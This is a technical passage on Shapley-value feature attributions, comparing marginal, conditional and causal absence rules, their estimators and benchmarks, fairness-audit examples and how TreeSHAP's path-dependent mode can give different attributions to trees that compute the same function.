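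Equal shares result from a poor estimate rather than from the rule itself. In the linear example with b₁ = 10, b₂ = 0 and no correlation, the conditional attributions for the input (1,1) are 10 and 0, but exact matching would give 5 and 5. In the y² example, x = 5 implies y = 5, so the rule would give x its 11.25 even if the distribution were known perfectly. The diabetes charts mix the two effects. The measurements are correlated, so the rule assigns some credit to unused features, and matching on very few rows distorts the amounts. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

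### Drawing plausible values

Aas and colleagues developed the first estimators in this setting that account for dependence between features. They kept Kernel SHAP's method for combining coalitions and replaced only the step that draws absent values. Each estimator draws absent values that fit the known features, runs the model on the completed rows and averages the outputs.

The simplest method assumes that all features follow a joint normal distribution. It estimates their means μ and covariance matrix Σ from the training data. From these it calculates a matrix B of coefficients for predicting the absent features from the known ones:

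$$B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$$

Given the known values, the absent features are then normal too, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

In the two-feature example, given x₁, x₂ has a mean of rx₁ and a variance of 1 − r², so the method draws x₂ from a narrower range when the correlation is stronger.

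Skewed columns such as income don't fit a normal distribution. The Gaussian copula method converts each value's rank in its column to the corresponding value of a normal distribution. It then draws absent values as above and converts them back to the original scale. This reproduces the shape of each column's distribution but still assumes that the columns depend on one another as normal variables do.

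A third method makes no assumption about shape and uses nearby training rows. It measures the distance Dₖ between the row to explain and training row k, using only the known features and adjusting for their scales and correlations. Closer rows get more weight:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

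The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. If σ is very large, all rows count equally and the method becomes the marginal rule. If σ is small, the estimate depends on a few close neighbours and is noisy. When many features are known, even the nearest rows are far away. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried a combined method, which uses nearby rows for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

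Later methods learn the dependence more flexibly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes two that also handle categorical features. One grows a separate decision tree for each coalition. The tree uses the known features to split the training data into groups with similar absent features, and the method draws absent values from the explained row's group. The other method trains a single neural network, a type of variational autoencoder, to reconstruct features hidden during training, and uses it for every coalition.

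### Predicting the average output directly

Regression methods estimate v(S) without sampling the absent features. They fit a regression that predicts the model's output f(x) from the known features alone. Minimising squared error makes the regression approximate the average output given those features, which is v(S). Each training target is f(x) computed on a real row, so the explained model never has to run on a row that mixes known values with sampled ones.

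The separate approach fits one regression for each coalition, while the surrogate approach fits a single regression for all of them and so needs a way to mark which features are absent. Olsen and colleagues set absent features to zero and add a yes-or-no column for each feature to distinguish a real zero from a withheld value. They also repeat every training row once for each coalition. With 1,000 training rows, this produces 254,000 rows for eight features and more than 65 million for 16.

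The two families take time at different stages. In one simulation, Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions of a model with eight features. The Monte Carlo methods, which sample values for the absent features, needed up to 15.9 million model calls. The most accurate of them, which assumed a normal distribution, took 37 minutes of processor time. Projection pursuit regression, which fits a flexible smooth function separately for each coalition, took under two minutes to train and then half a second to explain all 250 predictions.

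### What the benchmarks measure

Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data, where the true conditional attributions can be calculated. The hardest test used ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model whose output changes in steps. The table shows the mean absolute error per attribution over 1,000 test rows.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with the marginal rule | 1.182 |
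| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows combined with normal distribution | 0.199 |

TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for tree models, did no better than Kernel SHAP, with an error of 1.181.

The test defines the true attributions by the conditional rule, so an estimator that follows the marginal rule has an error even if it computes its own attributions perfectly. The 1.182 in the first row therefore mostly measures how far apart the two rules are on these data, while the differences among the other rows measure the quality of the estimates.

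Aas and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss a real model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' account activity. Kernel SHAP and the combined method agreed closely on features that were nearly independent of the others, but gave very different attributions for strongly dependent features. In one customer's chart, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues trust the combined method more because of the simulations, but the simulations only show that it estimates conditional attributions better and can't show that the customer's chart should use conditional attributions.

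Olsen and colleagues compared many more estimators. They simulated eight normally distributed features at four levels of correlation, with 1,000 training rows. Without correlation, the marginal rule was among the most accurate methods, as expected, because the two rules then agree. At high correlation it was often the least accurate. Methods that assumed a normal distribution were usually the most accurate, but the simulated data met that assumption. When the features followed the skewed Burr distribution, a method based on that distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder was generally second, and the normal-distribution method ranked lower than before. With only 100 training rows, the marginal rule did relatively better because there was too little data to learn the dependence well.

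Real data have no known true attributions, so Olsen and colleagues used a score that compares the estimate v̂(S) with the model's full prediction f(x), averaged over coalitions and test rows. On average,

$$E\bigl[(f(x) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(v(S) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(f(x) - v(S))^2\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the estimation error. The second is the part of the prediction that the known features cannot determine, and it is the same for every estimator. A lower score therefore means a better estimate of v(S), but the score does not show how close the estimate is to the truth. Errors in v(S) can also cancel in the Shapley formula. In the simulations, though, this score ranked the methods in much the same order as the true error did.

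In 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* added TabPFN to the comparison. TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training. This suits the separate approach, which needs a new regression for each coalition. Training that many regressions had previously taken too much computation for most deep learning models. The table combines the scores from both papers and shows the best version of TabPFN for each data set.

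| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Census income, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Nearby rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression in the 2023 study | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
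| TabPFN, separate | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The abalone measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, which explains the marginal rule's very high score on that data. The score again reflects a difference between the rules, since the marginal rule isn't designed to predict f(x) from the known features.

TabPFN scored best on the abalone and diabetes data, where the explained models are smooth. Tree-based regressions did better on the wine and census data, where the explained models consist of decision trees and their outputs jump. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended using a regression of the same kind as the explained model. The 2026 paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. That is fair for the census data, where TabPFN also took at most three days instead of 35, though on different hardware. On the wine data, its score is almost twice the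 best one, and some versions of TabPFN scored no better than the marginal rule. The gap in actual estimation error is proportionally larger than the gap in scores, because both scores include the same irreducible term.

TabPFN also accepts tables with missing values, so one shortcut is to give it the full table once and mark the absent features as missing. On the abalone data, this raised one version's score from 1.14 to 6.5. The paper suggests that this may be because TabPFN's artificial training tables rarely had whole columns missing. A model that accepts missing entries doesn't necessarily compute a conditional average from them.

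### Confidence intervals and the limits of more data

None of these methods indicates how uncertain an attribution is. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides confidence intervals for a related quantity, the importance of a feature across a whole data set. This importance is the average drop, using the Shapley weights, in the variation in the model's output left unexplained by the known features when the feature joins them.

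The method estimates the dependence between features with a Gaussian copula on one part of the data and calculates each row's contribution on the rest. The importance is the mean of these contributions, and their spread gives the interval. The calculation squares the difference between f(x) and an average of random draws, and the noise in that average makes the square too large. To remove this bias, Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the difference with each half and multiplies the two results.

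A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 rows and five independent features, the intervals contained it in 91% to 96% of 100 simulations. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68% and did not improve with more data. When the copula had the wrong form, the rates for the affected pair were 80% and 88%. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between the conditional and marginal rules also matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 and above, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group of correlated features or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

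Another simulation separates estimation error from the effect of the rule. The model is 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. x₁ contributes a variance of 4, and learning x₂ first explains 0.8² = 64% of it, or 2.56. Learning x₂ after x₁ explains nothing more. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a true conditional importance of 1.28, whereas its true marginal importance is 0.

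Gnasso estimated both in 60 simulated data sets. The conditional interval for x₂ excluded zero every time, while the marginal interval did so 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A larger sample would bring the conditional estimate closer to 1.28, not to 0. Gnasso therefore treats the two rules as having different targets, with neither a flawed version of the other. But it also calls the conditional result "a valid statement of model-internal feature use", which cannot be right for x₂.

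## Whether an attribution should describe the model or the data

Choosing between the marginal and conditional rules means deciding what an attribution should describe. Removing a feature means entering other values into the model under the marginal rule, and not knowing a fact about the world under the conditional rule. Most of the dispute is about which of these the user means.

### The case for the marginal rule

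*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal rule in causal terms. Its first premise is that SHAP explains the output of a program. A disease may cause the symptoms that a model uses to predict it, but inside the computer, the symptoms entered cause the output. The argument needs only this second relation and assumes nothing about the first. One objection is that many people use SHAP to learn about patients, not programs. The argument doesn't address their question, because it applies only to explaining why the program returned a particular output.

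The second premise is that a program's inputs can be set to any values, whether or not they match the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the values entered for them. The two normally match, but a user can enter a different weight for a patient without changing the height. Critics object that the resulting inputs may be impossible. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Replacing only the third almost always breaks this relation and produces rows the model has learned little about. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid the marginal rule.

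A defender can reply that the program's output for such a row is still a fact about the program. That fact matters to someone testing how the program handles faulty inputs, but the reply is weak for someone explaining an ordinary prediction, as the earlier example with bars of +300 and −250 showed.

The third premise is that treating a feature as known means setting it. Suppose a common cause links three features. Observing a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely, but setting it by hand tells us nothing about them. Causal inference writes the second operation as do(X = x). If a user sets the inputs in S and leaves the rest alone, the rest keep their usual joint distribution:

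$$E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here Y is the program's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal rule. This is why much of the literature calls that rule "interventional".

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model output expected by someone who knows only the features in S, and someone who knows a patient's weight also knows something about their body mass index. Janzing and colleagues object with an example in which the model ignores a feature that always equals one it uses. The conditional rule gives the ignored feature half the credit, which they regard as a plain error. They conclude that the marginal average, which the SHAP software computes and Lundberg and Lee present as an approximation, is the correct definition, and that the theory behind the software is wrong. In their view, better estimates of the conditional average make SHAP worse.

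Their experiments add little to the argument. They compare both rules on linear models and take each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the true attribution. That is the marginal rule's formula, so the conditional rule is counted as wrong wherever the two differ. Aas and colleagues' benchmark had the reverse problem, because it took the conditional rule's values as the truth.

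### The case for the conditional rule

Aas and colleagues took the opposite side. They objected, in Sarpong and Commey's summary, that inputs outside the data distribution can inflate the attributions of highly correlated features.

Frye and colleagues also argue for the conditional rule by comparing models that agree on all real data. Suppose features A and B are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. One program returns 100 × A and another returns 100 × B, so their outputs match on every row that can occur. The conditional rule runs them only on such rows, so for the input (1,1) it gives A and B 25 points each in both programs. The marginal rule gives all 50 points to A in the first program and to B in the second. Frye and colleagues consider this difference a defect because the two programs behave identically in use. They describe conditional attributions as measuring how a model depends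 on the information in a feature, regardless of the model's algebraic form.

This example also shows why better methods cannot settle the dispute. No rule can both give unused features zero and depend only on the model's outputs for real rows. Giving unused features zero means crediting only A in the first program and only B in the second, but both programs have the same outputs for real rows, so a rule based only on those outputs must give them the same attributions.

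Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which neither rule's formula defines the right answer. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the rest, the first five are at the opposite end from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, an outlier-detection model, classified every row correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the five features that break the pattern received the five largest attributions.

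Under the marginal rule, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong with minimal noise and two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. The marginal rule mixes values from rows near 0 with values from rows near 1, so it creates new outliers during the calculation. These error rates are stronger evidence than a benchmark that assumes one rule's attributions are correct. But off-data inputs do more harm here than usual, because an outlier detector is designed to react to them.

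### Choosing by use

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend the marginal rule when attributions should be "true to the model" and the conditional rule when they should be "true to the data", arguing that neither is right in general. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) likewise favours the marginal rule for loan applicants and the conditional rule for research on gene expression, and proposes a decomposition to unify the two.

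Chen and colleagues illustrate the first use with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions under each rule. They then replaced up to ten features, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

The test was almost bound to favour the marginal rule, because it measures the change in output when the average replaces a feature's value, and in a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly that change. A better reason to prefer the marginal rule here is that changing a feature the model ignores cannot help the applicant.

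Even so, a marginal chart does not show which features to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and any change to x would lower it. Yet x gets an attribution of +2, which might suggest raising it further. Switching to the conditional rule would not help, because the two rules agree when there is only one feature.

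Kumar and colleagues call the choice of rule a catch-22. The marginal rule depends on off-data inputs, while the conditional rule depends on which columns are explained. For example, suppose a model returns 100 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1,1), A and B get 37.5 points each. Now suppose someone adds a column C, an exact copy of B, and includes it in the explanation.

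| Columns explained | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Attribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37.5 | 37.5 | – |
| A, B and C | 41.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The predictions have not changed, but A has gained credit, and B and C together have less than B had alone. If B is a protected attribute such as sex, two auditors could disagree about how much effectively the same model depends on it.

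Another of their objections applies to both rules. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the Shapley formula splits the output equally among them, so features with values of 10, 1 and 1 each get a third. Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism that each rule is meaningful in its proper context. That is a fair answer to the catch-22, but it doesn't answer the multiplication example, where both rules give the same result and the equal split comes from the Shapley formula.

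### A fairness audit

Suppose a lender removes sex from a model but keeps a close proxy for it. This matches the first two-feature example, with A as the proxy and B as sex. The output is 100 or 0 depending only on A, and the two features agree in 90% of rows. The marginal rule correctly gives B zero because the model doesn't use it. But applicants with B = 1 score 90 on average, and those with B = 0 score 10. An auditor who takes the zero as evidence of equal treatment misses this 80-point gap.

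The conditional rule reveals a problem. It gives B +20 when B = 1 and −20 when B = 0, a difference of 40 points. This is only half the real gap, because the formula credits the other half to the proxy. The size of the bars is therefore a poor measure of the disparity. Comparing the two group averages gives the right number without any absence rule.

Chen and colleagues show that the conditional rule can give nonzero attributions to features the model never received. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it got a nonzero attribution and the other features were rated less important. They suggest using the rule this way to look for hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that checking correlations can also find proxies.

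The marginal rule gives zero importance to any feature the model doesn't use, which a developer can exploit. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second version made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, but its conditional importance stayed about the same. Conditional importance is less misleading for an audit of outcomes, while marginal importance correctly shows whether the model uses the sex column.

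### Looking for what predicts a disease

A medical researcher usually cares more about the patients than about one particular model. Many models may predict a disease equally well while using different measurements, but the marginal rule credits only the measurements the chosen model uses.

Chen and colleagues simulated such a search with real gene-expression data from people with leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, made an artificial drug response equal to the sum of those genes' expression levels plus noise, and trained a Lasso model to predict it. Lasso tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest, including some that affect the response. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking them by marginal attributions.

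Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, made the marginal rule about as effective as the conditional rule was on Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even a researcher who wants attributions that are true to the data doesn't necessarily need the conditional rule.

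Frye and colleagues give a more general reason to use the conditional rule. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, though this is not guaranteed for a poor model. They checked this with a model that predicts LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had used other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and credited each feature with the accuracy it added. The resulting importances were nearly the same as those from applying the conditional rule to the full model.

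A feature can predict a disease without causing it. A symptom can be as informative as a cause, and the conditional rule uses only the information that features carry, so it does not distinguish between them.

### The causal rule

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a rule that takes the direction of causes into account. It defines

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

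Janzing and colleagues write nearly the same formula as Heskes and colleagues, but their intervention changes only the model's input. In Heskes and colleagues' version, the intervention changes the feature in the world, which can then affect other features. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the values used for an absent temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

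Consider a model that uses only the second of two features, f = b·x₂. Both features average zero, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is a·x₁. When x₂ is known, the output is b·x₂ under every rule, so only v({1}) can differ. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ shifts x₂ and v({1}) = b·a·x₁. The attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[b\,a\,x_1 - 0\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[b\,x_2 - b\,x_2\bigr] = \tfrac12\,b\,a\,x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = b\,x_2 - \tfrac12\,b\,a\,x_1$$

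If x₂ causes x₁ instead, setting x₁ does not change x₂. Then v({1}) = 0, so the attribution is 0 for x₁ and b·x₂ for x₂. The conditional rule gives the same attributions whichever feature is the cause, because observing x₁ is equally informative about x₂ in both cases. The table shows the attributions of x₁ and x₂ for b = 10, a = 0.8 and the input (1,1).

| Relation between the features | Marginal rule | Conditional rule | Causal rule |
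|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| A third factor causes both | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| Each influences the other | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |

The causal rule can still produce inputs outside the data distribution. When a third factor causes two features, setting one of them breaks its relation to the other, as the marginal rule does.

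Heskes and colleagues compared the marginal and causal rules on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, were both about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule explained both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal rule also gave credit to the season, so its explanations for the two days differed, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. They argue that this is closer to how people explain events, though they leave it to user studies to confirm.

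Some researchers want the root cause to get all the credit for its indirect effect. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed earlier by Frye and two colleagues, count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the first row of the table, x₁ would then get 8 and x₂ would get 2. Restricting the orders makes the attributions sensitive to assumptions about very weak causes. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the model returns 1, each feature gets ¼. Declaring that the first feature causes the second, with zero strength, changes the attributions to 0 and ½, respectively.

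The causal rule needs information that the data usually can't provide. The user has to specify which features come before which and, for features with no clear order, whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. The software still has to estimate conditional distributions, with the difficulties described in the previous section. Two users with different causal assumptions will get different charts from the same model and data.

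### When the disease causes the measurements

In medicine, the disease often causes the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can mislead researchers who use the conditional rule. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and patients eat breakfast before a blood test. Diabetes raises the glucose reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes.

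Suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate little, breakfast can't account for the high reading, and the probability of diabetes is about 97%. If the patient ate a lot, the probability is about 0.2%. A high carbohydrate value therefore gets a negative attribution, and a reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it, and two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. Martin and Haufe avoid the bias by observing the feature whose importance they want to measure, but setting the features already in the coalition by intervention. In the Shapley formula, they replace the change in v with

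$$E\bigl[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\bigr] - E\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr]$$

Y here is the disease itself, not the model's output. Setting the glucose reading gives no information about its causes, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero. The table shows the attributions for a reading of 130, calculated from the numbers in the example.

| Carbohydrates eaten | Probability of diabetes | Conditional rule: glucose and carbohydrates | cc-Shapley: glucose and carbohydrates |
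|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.42 and 0 |
| 90 | 0.2% | −0.06 and −0.09 | −0.06 and 0 |

In the first row, the probability is 0.82 above the average of 0.15. The conditional attributions add up to this difference, but the cc-Shapley ones total only 0.42. The method treats the feature it measures differently from those in the coalition, so it no longer divides up a single value function, and local accuracy fails. It also gives zero to a feature that a good model needs to interpret the glucose reading. This makes cc-Shapley suitable for studying which measurements are related to a disease, but not for explaining why a model gave a patient a particular score.

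Intervening on every feature would not work for this purpose. Changing someone's glucose reading doesn't give them diabetes or cure it, so all the attributions would be zero. The causal rule of Heskes and colleagues avoids this because it explains the model's output, which does change with the reading. However, it can still give breakfast a nonzero attribution.

Martin and Haufe find the same bias in less obvious cases. In a simulation with body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar, the conditional rule made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, although on its own it was associated with a higher risk. cc-Shapley restored the expected direction. In real data on eight proteins, one protein had a slightly positive relation to the target both on its own and under cc-Shapley, but a mixed or negative one under the conditional rule.

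The method assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. It also needs two fitted models for every combination of feature and coalition, so in its present form it works only for a few features.

### Intervening on single arrows

The causal rule sets a whole feature at once. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that this can credit a feature with something it inherited from its cause. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow of the causal graph at a time. For example, it can pass a person's real age along the arrow from age to occupation while the arrow from age to the model's output still carries a random age. It must intervene on an arrow into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

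Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns the larger of two features. The first feature is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is the first plus another such number. For the input (1,2), they report attributions of 0.75 and 1.25 under the causal rule and 1.5 and 0.5 under DAG-SHAP. But they set the empty coalition's output to 0, while they average over random numbers for other coalitions. Using the average output of 1 for the empty coalition as well changes the comparison.

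| Method | Attribution of the first feature | Attribution of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The corrected figures support the method better than the published ones. The output here is always the sum of the two random numbers, each of which is 0.5 above its average, so an equal split credits each feature with exactly what it added. The causal rule gives the second feature part of the first feature's contribution.

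In the linear case above, where x₁ causes x₂, DAG-SHAP gives x₁ all of b·a·x₁, as asymmetric Shapley values do. The two methods differ when features interact, because DAG-SHAP can include a cause's direct effect on the output after its effect on other features.

The accuracy of DAG-SHAP is harder to interpret. For a neural network on census data, Sun and colleagues report a mean error of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the causal rule, 0.29 for the marginal rule and 0.61 for the conditional rule. They calculated the true values by splitting causes into separate copies for their different effects and applying asymmetric Shapley values to the copies. This benchmark treats arrows as DAG-SHAP does, so the other rules' errors partly measure how far their definitions differ from DAG-SHAP's.

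### Keeping the marginal rule near the data

Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that needs no causal graph. Their manifold-aware Shapley values fill in absent features as the marginal rule does, but use only completed rows that lie close to real data. In the earlier example, where the model outputs 1,100 at the impossible input (1,0), such a filter removes that input and changes the bars from +300 and −250 to +25 each.

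The same filter also again credits unused features. If A and B are always equal, it gives B 25 points for the program that returns 100 × A, just as the conditional rule does. Filtering therefore cannot remove the conflict between the two requirements.

When unusual rows are rare but possible, the result depends on how strict the filter is. In the fairness example, the two mixed combinations each make up 5% of the data. A filter that accepts them gives the marginal result of 50 points for the proxy and 0 for sex. A filter that rejects combinations rarer than 10% gives each feature 25 points, so sex, which the model doesn't use, gets more than the 20 points it gets under the conditional rule. Aas and colleagues' method of weighting nearby rows makes the transition gradual, but someone still has to choose the bandwidth.

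Chen and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of the rule. If a model's inputs were independent underlying factors, the marginal and conditional rules would agree, and mixing values from different rows would create no impossible inputs. In Sun and colleagues' example, these factors are the two random numbers. In real data, someone would first have to find the factors, and the chart would explain the prediction using factors that readers may not recognise.

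## How tree explainers handle absent features

A decision tree puts an input through yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether income is below $30,000, until the input reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or an XGBoost model, adds or averages the numbers from many trees.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate attributions without running the model on every coalition. Because the Shapley formula is linear, TreeSHAP can process one tree at a time and combine the results. It has two modes with different absence rules. The path-dependent mode uses only the trained trees, while the interventional mode needs background data and follows the marginal rule.

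### Averaging over the tree's branches

Lundberg and two colleagues published the path-dependent mode in 2018. A trained tree usually stores how many training rows went down each branch, and the method uses these counts instead of background data. To find v(S), the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a split tests a known feature, it follows the branch that the input takes. If a split tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by its number of training rows. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value.

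*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) uses six rows of data to show that the result is not the conditional expectation it was meant to be. Two rows have (X₁, X₂) = (0,0), one has (0,1), one has (1,0) and two have (1,1). The tree splits on X₁, then X₂, so each combination has its own leaf, with value F.

Suppose only X₂ = 0 is known. Three rows have X₂ = 0, and two of them have X₁ = 0, so the conditional expectation is

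$$\tfrac23 F(0,0) + \tfrac13 F(1,0)$$

The algorithm meets the split on X₁ first. X₁ is absent and three of the six rows go each way, so both branches get a weight of ½. Below that split it follows X₂ = 0 on both sides and returns

$$\tfrac12 F(0,0) + \tfrac12 F(1,0)$$

In this tree, the algorithm agrees with the marginal rule when only the lower feature is known and with the conditional rule when only the upper one is known. If only X₂ = 0 is known, it weights the branches by the counts at the top split. Those counts include rows with X₂ = 1, which the conditional expectation leaves out. If only X₁ = 0 is known, it takes the left branch, where two of the three rows have X₂ = 0, and returns ⅔F(0,0) + ⅓F(0,1), the correct conditional expectation.

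A fast way to calculate exact conditional attributions from a table of data is unlikely to exist. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that this problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

### Same predictions, opposite signs

If a feature's position in the tree decides which rule applies to it, rearranging the splits can change the attributions. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that this can happen even when the predictions stay the same. Their example has two features and four kinds of row.

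| X₁ | X₂ | Share of the data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 10% | −5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10% | −5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 10 |

Trees A and B both split on X₁ and X₂, but A splits on X₁ first and B splits on X₂ first. They have the same four leaves and give the same output for every input. The input to explain is (0.1, 0.2), which counts as low on both features and gets an output of 10.

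When only X₁ is known, the algorithm follows the low branch of tree A, which holds 30% of the data. Two-thirds of those rows have an output of 10 and one-third have −5, so v({1}) is 5. When only X₂ is known, the algorithm takes the low-X₂ leaf in each branch of the top split and weights it by that branch's share of the data, so v({2}) is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. In tree B the values are swapped, so v({1}) is −0.5 and v({2}) is 5.

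| Method | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attribution of X₁ | Attribution of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 10 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 7 | −0.5 | 5 | 10 | −1.25 | 4.25 |
| Marginal rule, either tree | 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional rule, either tree | 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The exact values 0.1 and 0.2 never occur in the data, so the last row uses the input (0,0), which falls in the same leaf. In this example the marginal and conditional rules agree, and the path-dependent mode matches neither. Someone reading the path-dependent values would conclude from tree A that X₁ raised the prediction and X₂ lowered it, and from tree B the reverse. More data would not resolve this contradiction, because the calculation depends only on the shares of the four kinds of row.

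Path-dependent attributions depend on how the tree was built as well as what it computes, so two trees that agree on every possible input can receive different attributions. This goes further than the behaviour Frye and colleagues objected to in the marginal rule, which can give different attributions to two models that agree on all real rows but differ on other inputs.

This mode can also give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the model's predictions. In the first two-feature example, where the model uses only A but B usually agrees with it, a tree with a single split on A gives A 50 points and B none. A tree that splits on B first, and then on A in both branches, makes the same predictions but gives A 30 points and B 20, as the conditional rule does. Random forests can produce such redundant trees because many of them choose each split from a random subset of the features, which may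 exclude A at the first split. But a feature that no tree splits on always gets zero, however strongly it is correlated with the others, so an auditor looking for proxies can't use this mode as a substitute for the conditional rule.

Training produces only one tree, but a slightly different training sample could have produced another that computes the same function. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a second pair of trees. Both output 2.03 if X₂ is negative; otherwise, they output 1 if X₁ is negative and 2 if X₁ is positive. One tree splits on X₂ first and the other on X₁. Training algorithms choose splits by criteria such as the variance left in the output, which is almost the same for both first splits, about 0.160 for X₂ and 0.158 for X₁.

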